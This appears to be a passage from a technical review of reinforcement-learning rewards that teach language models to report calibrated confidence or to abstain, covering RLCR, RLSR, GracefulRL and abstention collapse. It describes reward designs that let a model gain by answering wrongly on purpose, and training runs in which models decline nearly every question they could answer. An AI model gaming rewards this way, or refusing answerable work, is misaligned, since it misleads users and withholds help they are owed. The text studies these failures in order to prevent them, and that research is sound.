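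However, the Brier score would be a bad reward on its own. A wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0 gets a perfect score, so a model with a 30% chance of solving a problem would score better by answering wrongly on purpose.

### RLCR: correctness plus calibration

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, remove this incentive by adding a reward for correctness. Their method, Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards (RLCR), pays

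v − (v − c)².

Two stated confidences and two questions show how it works:

| Stated confidence | Reward if correct | Reward if wrong | Average when q = 0.9 | Average when q = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.99 | −0.81 | 0.81 | −0.27 |
| 0.3 | 0.51 | −0.09 | 0.45 | 0.09 |

On each question the accurate report earns more. In general, the expected reward is q minus the expected Brier score, or

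q² − (c − q)².

The best report is c = q, which earns q². Since q² grows with q, a model choosing between two answers earns the most by giving the one more likely to be correct. A deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 earns 0, which is never more than an honest attempt earns.

With this reward, a correct answer at stated confidence c earns 2c more than a wrong one, whereas under ordinary RLVR the difference is always 1. At a confidence of 0.05 the difference is only 0.1, so training reinforces a rare success on a hard problem less strongly. This could slow learning on hard problems, but the accuracy figures below show little sign of it.

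Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, without dividing by the standard deviation. One training set had 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each with eight paragraphs. They removed one of the two paragraphs needed for the answer from a third of the questions and both from another third, so that some questions would have too little evidence. The model reasoned, answered, analyzed what might be wrong with its answer and then stated its confidence.

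The comparisons included the untrained model, ordinary RLVR with a prompt for confidence, and RLVR with a classifier, a second 7B model trained to predict whether the first one's answers were correct. Calibration error here means the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy after sorting answers into ten bins by confidence. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The last three columns average six other sets of questions, including TriviaQA, GPQA and GSM8K:

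| | HotpotQA accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC | Other sets: accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| RLVR | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| RLVR with classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The RLVR figures match those of a model that always claims complete certainty, whose calibration error equals its error rate. RLCR nearly eliminated calibration error on HotpotQA, but gave about one fewer correct answer per 100 questions.

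But a model can be well calibrated even if its confidence is no higher on right answers than on wrong ones. A model with 62.1% accuracy that stated a confidence of 0.62 for every answer would have a calibration error of about 0 and a Brier score of about 0.235. RLCR's Brier score was 0.21, and RLVR's was 0.37. Most of RLCR's improvement over RLVR could therefore come from lower confidence overall, and a smaller part from giving right answers higher confidence than wrong ones.

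RLCR's advantage was less clear in mathematics. After training on 15,000 problems from Big-Math, RLCR matched the classifier's calibration error on mathematics (0.10) but ranked answers less well, with an AUROC of 0.67 compared with 0.78. Fine-tuning on 500 worked analyses of uncertainty before the reinforcement learning raised RLCR's AUROC to 0.78 but lowered accuracy on questions outside mathematics from 50.9% to 43.8%.

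Damani and colleagues also tested whether the reward or the written analysis improved calibration, and most of the improvement came from the reward. When they asked the RLVR model to analyze its uncertainty, its calibration error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. When they told the RLCR model to skip the analysis, its error rose from 0.03 to 0.09, and its responses were less than half as long. But the average error of 0.21 on unfamiliar questions, which Damani and colleagues call high, is a serious problem for anyone who wants to set a reliable threshold.

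### A reward averaged over thresholds

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, base the reward on the thresholds that users might choose. They first tried stating the threshold in the prompt. When that failed, they had the model report a confidence and averaged the reward over all possible thresholds.

For a threshold t, their reward is 1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 2t − 1 for abstaining, so answering pays when q > t. A report of c counts as an answer at every threshold up to c and as an abstention above it. If all thresholds between 0 and 1 are equally likely, a correct answer earns on average

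c + ∫ (2t − 1) dt from c to 1 = 2c − c²,

and a wrong one earns −c². These are exactly RLCR's rewards. The derivation explains what RLCR optimizes, which is average performance for users whose thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 1. If most users want thresholds near 0.95, the developer can give those thresholds more weight. Wu and colleagues also tried weighting the two extremes, which gives a reward based on the logarithm of the stated probability.

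They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on mathematics problems and tested it on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard ones. Their main measure compares the ratio of correct to wrong answers, averaged over all thresholds, with the ratio when the model answers everything. The score is the logarithm of the improvement. On this measure, the paper's best-known result is a gain of 0.806 for the 4-billion-parameter model, compared with 0.207 for GPT-5.

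An answer with confidence c passes a fraction c of all thresholds, so the gain is the logarithm of the ratio of mean confidence in correct answers to mean confidence in wrong ones. With natural logarithms, a gain of 0.806 means that the small model was on average 2.24 times as confident when right as when wrong, compared with 1.23 times for GPT-5. The gain doesn't measure calibration, because dividing every stated confidence by ten would leave it unchanged.

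It also doesn't show that the small model is more reliable. The small model solved 38.5% of the problems, while GPT-5 solved 68%. Averaged over thresholds, the small model gave about 1.4 correct answers per wrong answer and GPT-5 gave 2.6. Using GPT-5 for comparison also makes the result look better than using o4-mini would, since o4-mini had a gain of 0.515. A comparison with the same small model after ordinary PPO training is more informative. That version had a gain of only 0.101 and slightly lower accuracy (36.1%), which shows that confidence training taught the model to distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones on this kind of problem.

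Confidence can also come from the critic, an additional network in PPO that estimates the chance of success when the reward is for correctness. On BeyondAIME, the critic's prediction at the end of the response had a gain of 1.202 and a calibration error of 0.061, better than any of the stated confidences. It transferred less well to SimpleQA's factual questions, where its gain was 0.211, compared with 0.411 for a model trained to state its confidence.

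The SimpleQA results give weak support to Wu and colleagues' description of calibration as a transferable skill. The model's calibration error was 0.459, close to Gemini 2.5 Pro's but well above GPT-5's 0.098. It answered only 5.8% of the questions correctly, so it would have been far better calibrated if it had reported a confidence of 0.06 every time. The published figures also imply that, at a threshold of 0.5, it would have released at least 40 wrong answers per 100 questions. At most 11% of its released answers would have been correct, compared with at least half for a calibrated model.

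### Flagging single claims

A confidence report for a whole response can't show the user which part to doubt. Wu and colleagues therefore also trained models to write solutions in steps and attach a confidence to each. The interface highlights steps whose confidence is below the user's threshold instead of removing them, because later steps may depend on them.

Only the final answer can be checked during training, so the algorithm combines the step confidences into one number and applies the usual reward to it. Multiplying them treats errors in different steps as independent. A ten-step solution with 80% confidence in every step then has an overall confidence of about 11%, which may be appropriate for a wrong solution even though no single step looks doubtful. If the algorithm uses the lowest step confidence instead, the overall confidence is 11% only when some step has a confidence of 11%,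 which encourages the model to find the weakest step.

The lowest-confidence rule worked better for individual steps. With GPT-5 judging whether each step was correct, it gave a gain of 0.301, compared with 0.183 for multiplication and 0.027 before training. A gain of 0.301 means the model was about 1.35 times as confident in correct steps as in wrong ones. That may help a reader decide which steps to check first, but the highlighting would still miss many errors.

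### Confidence rewards that favor wrong answers

RLCR's protection against deliberate errors depends on the weight of the Brier penalty. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, worked out which rewards are safe in general. Let f(c) be the reward for a correct answer and g(c) the reward for a wrong one. Honest reports are optimal, and more accurate answers never earn less, if

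f′(c)/(c − 1) = g′(c)/c ≤ 0

for every c and if f is at least as large as g as c approaches 0. For RLCR, both fractions equal −2. Tan and colleagues also prove that averaging over thresholds, as Wu and colleagues do, gives a safe reward for any choice of weights.

Doubling RLCR's Brier penalty breaks the rule. An honest attempt then earns q(2q − 1) on average, which is negative when q is below 0.5, while a wrong answer with no confidence still earns 0. Replacing the Brier score with the logarithmic score, another proper scoring rule, makes deliberate errors pay when q is below about 0.65. Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with these rewards on a version of HotpotQA with missing evidence. Its accuracy, in percent, was:

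| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7 | 42.5 | 21.0 |
| RLCR | 63.2 | 41.8 | 20.3 |
| RLCR with a doubled Brier penalty | 53.0 | 23.2 | 9.6 |
| Correctness plus logarithmic score | 20.2 | 6.2 | 2.0 |
| Brier score only | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The proportional losses were greatest on hard questions, as the theory predicts. Some models ended up replying "Unknown" with a confidence of 0, because the doubled penalty in effect rewarded abstaining when the chance of a correct answer was below 50%. A developer might want that incentive, but would want to choose it deliberately.

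Whether a model exploits such a reward also depends on the task. With the doubled penalty, accuracy fell to almost zero on DeepMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, but hardly changed on BigMath, even on hard problems that the model solved only about a third of the time. Tan and colleagues do not establish why. A logarithmic score with a smaller weight caused no visible loss of accuracy, and they suggest keeping stated confidences slightly away from 0 and 1 to make it safe in theory as well.

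Safe rewards can differ in how much they penalize overconfidence relative to underconfidence. RLCR penalizes a report that is 0.2 too high as much as one that is 0.2 too low. Tan and colleagues constructed other safe rewards that penalize one error more than the other, and the trained models' confidence mostly shifted in the expected direction. A developer of a medical model might reasonably prefer a reward that favors underconfidence. But the reward that favored it most strongly lowered accuracy on easy DeepMath problems from 53% to 33%, so meeting the mathematical condition for a safe reward doesn't guarantee that a model learns well.

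### Calibration and ranking

Even perfectly calibrated confidence may not separate right answers from wrong ones, as in Mohandas's example of a model with the same confidence in every answer. Conversely, a model that stated 0.52 for every correct answer and 0.51 for every wrong one would be poorly calibrated, but a threshold between the two values would separate them perfectly.

The risk–coverage curve measures this ability to separate answers. To draw it, sort the answers from most to least confident, accept them one at a time, and plot the share of accepted answers that are wrong (the risk) against the share accepted (the coverage). The area under the curve, or AURC, is the average of these risks, and lower is better. Suppose five answers, in order of confidence, are right, right, wrong, right and wrong:

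| Answers accepted | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers among them | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Risk | 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.40 |

The AURC is (0 + 0 + 0.33 + 0.25 + 0.40)/5, or about 0.20. Swapping the third and fourth answers would put all the correct ones first and reduce the AURC to 0.13, the lowest possible value with two errors. If both errors came first, it would be 0.71.

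*Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (Luo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) turns the AURC into a reward. Its method, Reinforcement Learning for Selection Reward (RLSR), ranks all the responses in a training batch by stated confidence and gives higher weights to more confident responses. The reward is the response's weight, with a minus sign if the response is wrong. With five responses, the weights from most to least confident are 2.28, 1.28, 0.78, 0.45 and 0.20. The two errors in the example have weights of 0.78 and 0.20, and their sum divided by five is again the AURC, 0.20.

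Across a batch, the expected total is highest when the responses most likely to be correct rank highest. But with the other reports held fixed, a single response with weight w and probability q of being correct earns (2q − 1)w on average. The model maximizes this by giving the response the highest possible rank if q is above 0.5 and the lowest if q is below, so it has little direct reason to report 0.7 on one question and 0.9 on another. Tan and colleagues also note that RLSR isn't a proper scoring rule, so it doesn't necessarily reward calibrated reports.

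In practice the ranking did improve. These are Luo and colleagues' results for Qwen2.5-7B trained on HotpotQA:

| | AURC | Calibration error | Accuracy, most confident 10% | Accuracy, most confident 50% | AURC, other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.60 | 0.57 | 46.0% | 37.8% | 0.44 |
| RLVR | 0.56 | 0.56 | 45.5% | 41.8% | 0.47 |
| RLCR | 0.51 | 0.05 | 53.5% | 50.4% | 0.46 |
| RLSR | 0.44 | 0.24 | 66.0% | 57.2% | 0.41 |

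RLCR was much better calibrated, but RLSR's confidence ranked answers better, which is good evidence that a method can be better at one and worse at the other. On HotpotQA questions that all the methods answered correctly or all answered incorrectly, RLCR's mean confidence was 0.45 for correct answers and 0.39 for wrong ones, while RLSR's was 0.89 and 0.52. In mathematics, the difference in AURC was much smaller (0.24 compared with 0.26).

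The size of RLSR's advantage is less certain. When Damani and colleagues tested RLCR on the same six other sets, it was more accurate than the untrained model and ranked answers much better. But in Luo and colleagues' run, RLCR's AURC on those sets was slightly worse than the untrained model's, possibly because their version of RLCR trained less well. RLSR also needs large batches to approximate a ranking over all questions. When Luo and colleagues cut the batch from 48 questions to 32, RLSR's AURC on the other sets worsened from 0.41 to 0.47, no better than RLCR's.

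Luo and colleagues call their work the first to align language models with selective prediction. This is true at most for reinforcement learning with this kind of reward, because *Calibrating LLMs for Selective Prediction* presents SelectLLM, which also builds selective prediction into fine-tuning.

### Acting on the number

A confidence report that is poorly calibrated but ranks answers well can still be useful if someone chooses the threshold by testing. Luo and colleagues did this with MedQA's medical questions, which their models answered correctly 57% to 59% of the time. They looked for a threshold that would give each model 75% selective accuracy on 1,272 questions, then applied it to 1,273 others. RLSR reached 78.9% on the second set and RLCR reached 72.2%, while no threshold met the target for RLVR.

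These percentages are based on very few answers. RLSR released 3.0% of the second set, about 38 answers with 30 correct, and RLCR released 1.4%, about 18 answers with 13 correct. If one of RLCR's wrong answers had been correct, it would have been above the target. It is clearer from the test that neither model could safely answer many questions, and a clinic using RLSR would still need someone to handle 97% of them.

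A threshold chosen on a sample may also look good only by chance. *COIN* presents a method for setting the threshold with a statistical guarantee that the share of released answers that are wrong stays within a limit the user chooses. Such a guarantee can make up for poor calibration, but only if later questions resemble those in the sample. It can't improve a confidence score that ranks answers poorly, and the only threshold that meets the limit may then release almost no answers.

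The stated confidence may also have little connection with what the model does. In RLCR the model gives its answer before it states a confidence, and it can word a guess with a confidence of 0.1 as assertively as an answer it is certain of. The reward doesn't require the model to soften the wording, search again or ask for missing information. This mismatch between confidence and action matters more in tasks with several steps. Tan and colleagues leave open whether a model without enough evidence should guess with a confidence near 0 or say "not enough information" with a confidence of 1. Software that releases only answers above a confidence threshold would withhold the first response and release the second.

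A model's confidence reports for different answers to the same question can also contradict each other. Damani and colleagues sampled several responses to each question, averaged the confidence for each distinct answer, and added up the averages. The total was close to 1 on HotpotQA, as it should be if only one answer can be correct, but it was often above 1 on unfamiliar questions. A model might then give two users conflicting answers, each with a confidence of 0.7, and a threshold of 0.6 would release both.

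## Whether training to abstain ends in abstaining on everything

A model trained to abstain may end up abstaining on everything, a risk that doesn't arise for a model that always answers and states its confidence. Several of the training runs described so far ended with a model that declined nearly every question. Che and colleagues argue that gradient training itself can cause this abstention collapse even when the reward is right, so better tuning of the reward may not prevent it. Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, find the same weakness but propose a different fix.

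Chow's rule is the best policy under the ternary reward. But training takes many small steps, each in the direction that raises the average reward fastest at that moment, and it may stall far from that policy.

### Why the gradient disappears

Suppose a model first decides whether to answer, and does so with probability a = 1/(1 + e^(−v)), where v is a number that training adjusts. Answering earns m = (1 + λ)q − λ on average and abstaining earns 0, so the expected reward is a·m. If v changes slightly, the expected reward changes at the rate

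a(1 − a)m.

The factor a(1 − a) is 0.25 when the model answers 50% of the time, about 0.01 when it answers 1% of the time, and about 0.0001 at 0.01%. A model that almost never answers therefore learns almost nothing about whether to answer. This is a known effect called saturation.

Che and colleagues add that saturation also disables the usual safeguard, the penalty (with weight β) for drifting from a reference model. If v₀ is the reference model's value of v, the rate becomes

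a(1 − a)[m − β(v − v₀)].

The penalty pulls the model back towards v₀, but the same factor, a(1 − a), multiplies this pull. As the model drifts towards abstaining, the distance v − v₀ grows steadily while a(1 − a) shrinks exponentially, so both forces fade.

If each question had its own v, saturation would only slow training down. The value of v would rise on easy questions and fall on hard ones, and the decisions would approach Chow's rule as β got smaller. But a language model uses the same parameters for all questions, so the hard ones can drag the easy ones down. In the mathematical model, collapse requires three conditions:

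1. Answering every question loses points on average, because the mean of q is below the answer threshold.
2. The questions share the parameters that decide whether to answer, and these can separate easy from hard questions only to a limited degree.
3. The model chooses whether to abstain during training.

In one example, five questions are equally common, four with q = 0.25 and one with q = 0.95, and the error penalty is 4.5, which puts the threshold for answering at 0.82. Answering a hard question loses about 3.1 points on average, and answering the easy one gains about 0.7. Averaged over the five questions, a model that answers everything scores −2.36, a model that answers nothing scores 0, and the best policy, answering only the easy question, scores 0.15. Moving from answering everything to answering nothing therefore achieves 94% of the possible improvement, so the run would look successful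 to a developer who watched only the reward curve.

The curve even looks like that of a successful run. Once answers are rare, v falls at a rate of about a|m|, where m is now the average over all questions. Because a is then roughly e^v, a falls at a rate of about a²|m|, which gives a ≈ 1/(|m|t) after training time t. The average loss shrinks in the same way, quickly at first and then more and more slowly. The small differences the model learns between questions can eventually lead it to answer the easy ones again, but this may take longer than any realistic training run.

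Strengthening the safeguard isn't a simple solution. If the reference model answers 88% of the time, a model that abstains on everything has a Kullback–Leibler divergence from it of ln(1/0.12), or about 2.1. With β = 0.01, the penalty is 0.02 points per question, while abstaining avoids a loss of about 2 points. An entropy bonus, which rewards varied behavior, also shrinks with a(1 − a). The divergence in the opposite direction doesn't shrink, because it grows without limit as answers become rarer, but standard training doesn't use it.

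### Collapse in trained models

Che and colleagues tested the theory on Qwen2.5 models with short factual questions from TriviaQA and PopQA. In the training set, 80% of the questions were hard, with a success rate of 15% to 35%, and 20% were easy, with a success rate of at least 90%. The answer threshold was 0.82. The model's first token had to be a symbol for either answering or refusing, so they could read the probability of answering directly. They used RLOO, an algorithm that compares each response's reward with the average reward of the others in its group and doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

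In all three runs with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the median probability of answering 500 held-out easy questions fell from 1.000 to below 0.008 within ten updates. By update 8,000 it was below 0.00002. But when the researchers forced the model to answer each question 256 times, between 94% and 97% of its answers were still correct.

A control shows that the reward signal from the hard questions caused the collapse. When Che and colleagues removed that signal and left everything else the same, including the penalty for drifting from the reference model, the median probability of answering the easy questions stayed at 1.000 in all three paired runs. At the end of training, the collapsed models had a reward gradient of 0 and almost no pull towards the reference model, while the reward gradient in the control had a magnitude of 108.

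The 7-billion-parameter model abstained more often at the start, answering only 51% of the questions it could answer. It also collapsed within ten updates, and for about the next 6,000 it answered roughly one easy question in 10,000. It recovered between updates 6,300 and 7,900, and by the end its median probability of answering was back at 1.0, although the mean was only 0.65. This supports the prediction that a collapsed model can escape late, but a single run gives little idea of how long the escape usually takes.

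The control is good evidence that hard questions can make a model abstain on easy ones. But the setup favored collapse, because Che and colleagues chose the mixture to satisfy the first condition and made the model decide whether to abstain before reasoning about the question, when it had less information. They acknowledge that they didn't test refusals in free text.

### How GRPO loses the size of the penalty

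GRPO adds a second problem by dividing by the group's standard deviation. He and colleagues show that if a group contains only two different rewards, the advantages depend on how many responses received each reward but not on how far apart the rewards are. The table compares a group with two outcomes and a group with three:

| Group of eight | λ | With division: correct / wrong / abstained | Without division: correct / wrong / abstained |
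|---|---|---|---|
| 6 correct, 2 wrong | 1 | 0.58 / −1.73 / – | 0.5 / −1.5 / – |
| 6 correct, 2 wrong | 9 | 0.58 / −1.73 / – | 2.5 / −7.5 / – |
| 4 correct, 2 wrong, 2 abstentions | 1 | 0.90 / −1.51 / −0.30 | 0.75 / −1.25 / −0.25 |
| 4 correct, 2 wrong, 2 abstentions | 9 | 0.65 / −1.72 / 0.42 | 2.75 / −7.25 / 1.75 |

In the first group, raising λ from 1 to 9 multiplies both the gap between the rewards and their standard deviation by five, so the division cancels the change. In the second group, the penalty's size still matters, because a higher λ turns the advantage of an abstention from negative to positive. But He and colleagues found that such groups were rare in training and became rarer. Groups in which all responses earned the same reward came to dominate, and most of the others had two reward values.

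The loss matters most when a model has begun to abstain on nearly everything. A group then contains at most one answer. Among seven abstentions, the advantage is +2.65 for a correct answer and −2.65 for a wrong one, regardless of the penalty. Answering therefore has a positive average advantage whenever q is above 0.5, as if λ were 1. For a question with q = 0.7 and λ = 9, an answer's average advantage is about +1.06 with the division and −1.75 without it, so GRPO pushes the model towards an answer that the developer meant to discourage.

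When answers are more common, groups with three outcomes restore the penalty's influence and push the other way. Che and colleagues calculate that on questions between 0.5 and the intended threshold, the two forces balance at about one answer per group. The group size, which developers usually choose for reasons of cost, then determines how often the model answers. They confirmed several of these predictions on real questions, but trained only a four-parameter decision rule on top of a frozen model. For example, enlarging the groups from 64 to 256 lowered the answer rate at which the penalty lost its influence by a factor of 3.8, close to the predicted 4.

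Reinforced Hesitation and RLEC (He and colleagues' method for stated confidence targets) both drop the division, which restores the penalty. This doesn't prevent collapse, since the full models in Che and colleagues' experiments collapsed under RLOO, which has no division. Discarding groups in which all rewards are equal and sampling new ones, as DAPO (an extension of GRPO) does, doesn't help either. Each update then moves the model further but needs more responses, and the expected movement per response stays the same.

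### Moving abstention into a confidence report

Che and colleagues conclude that models should not choose whether to abstain during training. Their repair is to train a confidence report c, as RLCR does, and apply the threshold later. With v now standing for 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong, the reward is

αv + 1 − (v − c)².

With α = 1, this reward equals RLCR's plus a constant, and the researchers recommend an α above 1. If the reported confidence is accurate, a small increase in q raises the expected reward at the rate α − 1 + 2q. Under RLCR the rate is only 2q, so the incentive is weak on the hardest questions, where q is close to 0. With α = 2, the value used in the experiments, the rate is always at least 1.

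The model avoids collapsing into abstaining on everything because it reports a confidence c every time. If c is far too low, the gradient with respect to c is 2(q − c), which grows with the error. But a proper scoring rule alone isn't enough. In a simulation, Che and colleagues gave every confidence below the threshold of 0.75 the same score, since all of them lead to abstention. This left no gradient below the threshold, and the model's confidence fell to 0.7499.

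On the mixture that had caused collapse, coverage at 1.5 billion parameters rose from 47% to 78–81%, and accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. The single run at 7 billion parameters ended with 98% coverage and 94% accuracy. Training moved in the right direction, but these results are a weak test of caution because at 94% accuracy there is little left to abstain on. The confidence also came from a small added component that read the model's internal state after the question. Che and colleagues did not test confidence that the model states in words, which RLCR uses.

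### Keeping abstention as an action

A confidence report is less useful when declining means taking an action, such as undoing changes to a database or handing a task to another system. Arora and colleagues call any such safe alternative a fallback, including abstention. The reward is 1 for success, c for a fallback and 0 for an error, where c is a chosen value between 0 and 1, not a confidence. As with partial credit for abstaining, the threshold for answering is c, so c = 0.8 corresponds to λ = 4.

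They prove that the gradient of the average reward vanishes as any one outcome approaches certainty, which extends the saturation argument to models that generate long responses. Their method, GracefulRL, therefore maximizes a different quantity for each question:

(1 − c) log P(success) + c log(1 − P(error)).

The logarithm keeps the gradient from vanishing because it responds to proportional changes. Raising the chance of success from 0.1% to 0.2% increases log P(success) as much as raising it from 25% to 50%. In the simple model with a single v, the derivative of log a with respect to v is 1 − a, which approaches 1 as the model stops answering, whereas the derivative of a approaches 0. The second term discourages errors and treats successes and fallbacks alike.

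The algorithm turns this objective into weights on sampled responses:

1. The model produces N responses to a question, and a checker labels each one a success, a fallback or an error.
2. The successes share a weight of 1 − c, so each of S successes receives (1 − c)/(S + ε).
3. The successes and the F fallbacks share a weight of c, so each of them also receives c/(S + F + ε). Errors receive 0.
4. The algorithm subtracts the group's average weight from each response's weight and uses the result as the advantage.

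The smoothing constant ε reduces the weight of rare successes, which makes updates less noisy but slightly biased. With ε = 0, step 2 gives a single success the same total weight as 20 successes combined.

Suppose c = 0.4 and a group has one correct answer, five abstentions and two wrong answers. Under the ordinary reward, each abstention has an advantage of +0.025 before any division, because only a third of the answers are correct, below the threshold of 0.4. Under GracefulRL with ε = 0, the correct answer has an advantage of +0.54, each abstention −0.06 and each wrong answer −0.13. If the group contains a correct answer, GracefulRL favors abstaining only when wrong answers make up more than 1 − c of all responses. As the model abstains more, wrong answers become rare and the update discourages further abstention. Under the ordinary reward, whether abstaining is favored depends on the ratio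 of correct to wrong answers, which need not change as the model abstains more.

The same arithmetic shows that GracefulRL changes the optimal policy. If a model can't tell which of its attempts at a question will succeed, the objective is highest when it always answers if q is at least c, and otherwise answers with probability (1 − c)/(1 − q). For c = 0.8 and q = 0.3, it answers 29% of the time and is wrong 20% of the time. Under Chow's rule, it would always abstain. Continuing to attempt such questions protects the model from collapse and gives it a chance to learn, but the user receives some answers whose chance of being correct is well below the stated threshold.

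The guarantee also applies only to the expected gradient. If one response in 1,000 would succeed, about 97% of groups of 32 responses contain no success, and in those groups the algorithm can only reinforce abstention. The guarantee therefore depends on the other 3% of groups offsetting them on average.

### Mazes, mathematics and Minesweeper

Arora and colleagues first tested the method in SafeMaze, where a neural network with 4 million parameters has up to 50 steps to reach a goal in a 15-by-15 grid. The fallback is a nearby safe square, reachable through an open passage. Hitting a wall or running out of time is an error. Every maze has a solution, so a network that always goes to the safe square is abstaining on mazes it could have learned to solve.

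With a fallback reward of 0.4, both GRPO and RLOO reached that state within a few updates. Further tests with RLOO showed little room for tuning the reward. At 0.1 the network stopped using the safe square, at 0.2 it kept some successes but soon stopped improving, and at 0.3 or more it always went to the safe square. None of the entropy bonuses tested preserved any success, as Che and colleagues' analysis would predict.

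GracefulRL learned useful policies across the range of c and achieved more successes with fewer errors than two other remedies. One sets the fallback reward to a fraction of the current success rate. The other, Delightful Policy Gradient, modifies the updates to help a policy stop making bad choices it is nearly certain to make. But at c = 0.8, GracefulRL still collapsed with 16 and 32 responses per group, and kept some successes only with 64. This fits the problem with rare successes and means that the most cautious settings take the most compute to train.

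Arora and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base on about 17,000 competition math problems. They trained each model on five values of c at once, using a sentence in the prompt to mark each value. These sentences ranged from an instruction to always attempt an answer (c = 0) to an instruction to avoid guessing (c = 0.8). With RLOO and c = 0.4, the 1.7B model ended up abstaining on every training problem. With GracefulRL, it ended training with 21% correct answers and 58% abstentions. These runs lasted 1,000 to 1,500 updates, far fewer than the roughly 6,000 for which Che and colleagues' 7B model remained collapsed. They also used no penalty for drifting from a reference model, so collapse can happen without one.

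In the main result, for the 4B model on AIME problems from 2024 to 2026, setting c to 0.8 instead of 0 lowered the error rate from 79.1% to 8.9% and the success rate by only 3.1 percentage points. The model therefore abstained very selectively, replacing about 70 wrong answers and three correct ones per 100 attempts. But its selective accuracy can't have been above 67%, because at most 20.9% of attempts succeeded at c = 0 and so at most 17.8% did at c = 0.8. A policy that followed the 80% threshold would have reached at least 80%. The gap is in the direction expected from GracefulRL's objective, although imperfect training could also explain it.

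The model's written reasoning suggests that it attempts the problem before deciding whether to abstain. In one selected example, it derived a fraction where it needed a whole number, noted that it had probably made a mistake, and abstained. This is closer to what a user would want than a decision on the first token, though a few examples don't show how often the model's stated reason for abstaining is the real one.

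GracefulRL also gave more correct answers at lower error rates than RLCR with a threshold, for both model sizes. This is the nearest thing to a direct comparison of the two repairs, but it probably understates what confidence reports can do:

- The 1.7B model trained with RLCR reported only three confidence values, 0, 0.1 and 0.2, so a threshold had little to work with.
- The 4B model's accuracy on AIME peaked at around update 400 and then fell while its Brier score improved. The test used the model from update 800, which had the highest validation reward.
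- GracefulRL's logarithmic objective may improve problem-solving by itself, whereas RLCR used RLOO.

Che and colleagues would expect this fall in accuracy from a reward with α = 1, but nobody has tested whether a larger α would have prevented it. Arora and colleagues suggest also training confidence with a logarithmic objective. A fair comparison would include both the larger α and the logarithmic objective.

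A single confidence report isn't enough for Minesweeper. The model plays on a 6-by-6 board with six hidden mines and reveals one cell per turn. Revealing all 30 safe cells is a success, revealing a mine or making an invalid move is an error, and running out of turns is a fallback. Each move changes what the model knows, and it can't take back a move that hits a mine, so a confidence reported after the game would come too late. A developer could ask for a confidence before every move, but would then need a reward for each report and a rule for what to do when confidence is low.

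Arora and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 on boards with eight turns and tested it on 500 new boards with twelve. The comparison method, MaxRL, maximizes log P(success) and gives no credit for a fallback. The results, in percent, were:

| Method | c | Success | Fallback | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxRL | 0 | 67.4 | 15.6 | 17.0 |
| GracefulRL | 0.25 | 66.0 | 20.6 | 13.4 |
| GracefulRL | 0.5 | 77.4 | 16.6 | 6.0 |
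| GracefulRL | 0.75 | 73.6 | 20.8 | 5.6 |
| RLOO | 0.5 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

At c = 0.5, caution reduced errors and also increased successes by ten points. The researchers suggest that avoiding mines keeps the model in positions it can still win. The boards may contribute to this, since a player can solve all of them by logic and never has to guess. MaxRL's errors became more frequent late in the game, when a risky move might still win and a safe one earned nothing. The result at c = 0.25 doesn't fit a smooth trend, and with only one training run per setting, some of the differences may be due to chance.

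### Why other models kept answering

TruthRL and most of the Reinforced Hesitation models learned to abstain without doing so on every question, even though both methods treat abstention as an action and use the ternary reward. Che and colleagues suggest that TruthRL's training data didn't satisfy their first condition, because retrieved documents make questions easier. They also note that at λ = 1 GRPO has no penalty size to erase. This explains why GRPO didn't distort TruthRL's threshold, but not why the model didn't end up abstaining on everything.

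Results reported in earlier sections allow a rough check of the first condition, by comparing accuracy before training with the answer threshold:

| Model | Accuracy before training | Answer threshold | Abstentions after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite on MedMCQA | 48% | 37.5% | 7% |
| Granite on MedMCQA | 48% | 50% | 78% |
| Granite on MedMCQA | 48% | 65% | 100% |
| Qwen-3-4B on MedMCQA | 71% | 65% | 41% |
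| SafeMaze network, RLOO | about 20% | 10% | almost none |
| SafeMaze network, RLOO | about 20% | 30% or more | 100% |
| TruthRL, Llama without retrieval | 38% | 50% | 48% |

The first six rows fit the theory well. Abstention took over when the threshold was above the initial accuracy but not when it was below. The collapse of TruthRL's model under a rule-based checker also fits, since a checker that rejects correct answers in unexpected wording makes the model look less accurate than it is.

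The last row is the exception. Answering everything would have lost points on average over TruthRL's four test sets, yet the model still answered about half the questions. This is consistent with the theory, because the first condition is necessary for collapse but not sufficient, and the training questions may have been easier than the test questions. But easy data may not be the whole explanation. The model may have separated easy from hard questions well enough that learning to abstain on the hard ones didn't make it abstain on the easy ones, though neither group of researchers tested this.

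Reinforced Hesitation did collapse once, when the model trained with λ = 20 on Knights & Knaves abstained on every puzzle. Training missed a better policy, since the λ = 10 model scored well above 0 under the λ = 20 penalty. At lower penalties, the models may have avoided collapse because their accuracy rose fast enough for answering to stay worthwhile. On MATH, the λ = 0 model reached 88.5% accuracy, just under the 91% threshold for λ = 10, and the λ = 10 model still answered about two thirds of the problems. Working on a problem before deciding whether to answer may also have helped, but it can't be enough on its own, because the model that collapsed under RLOO in Arora and colleagues' mathematics experiment also reasoned first.

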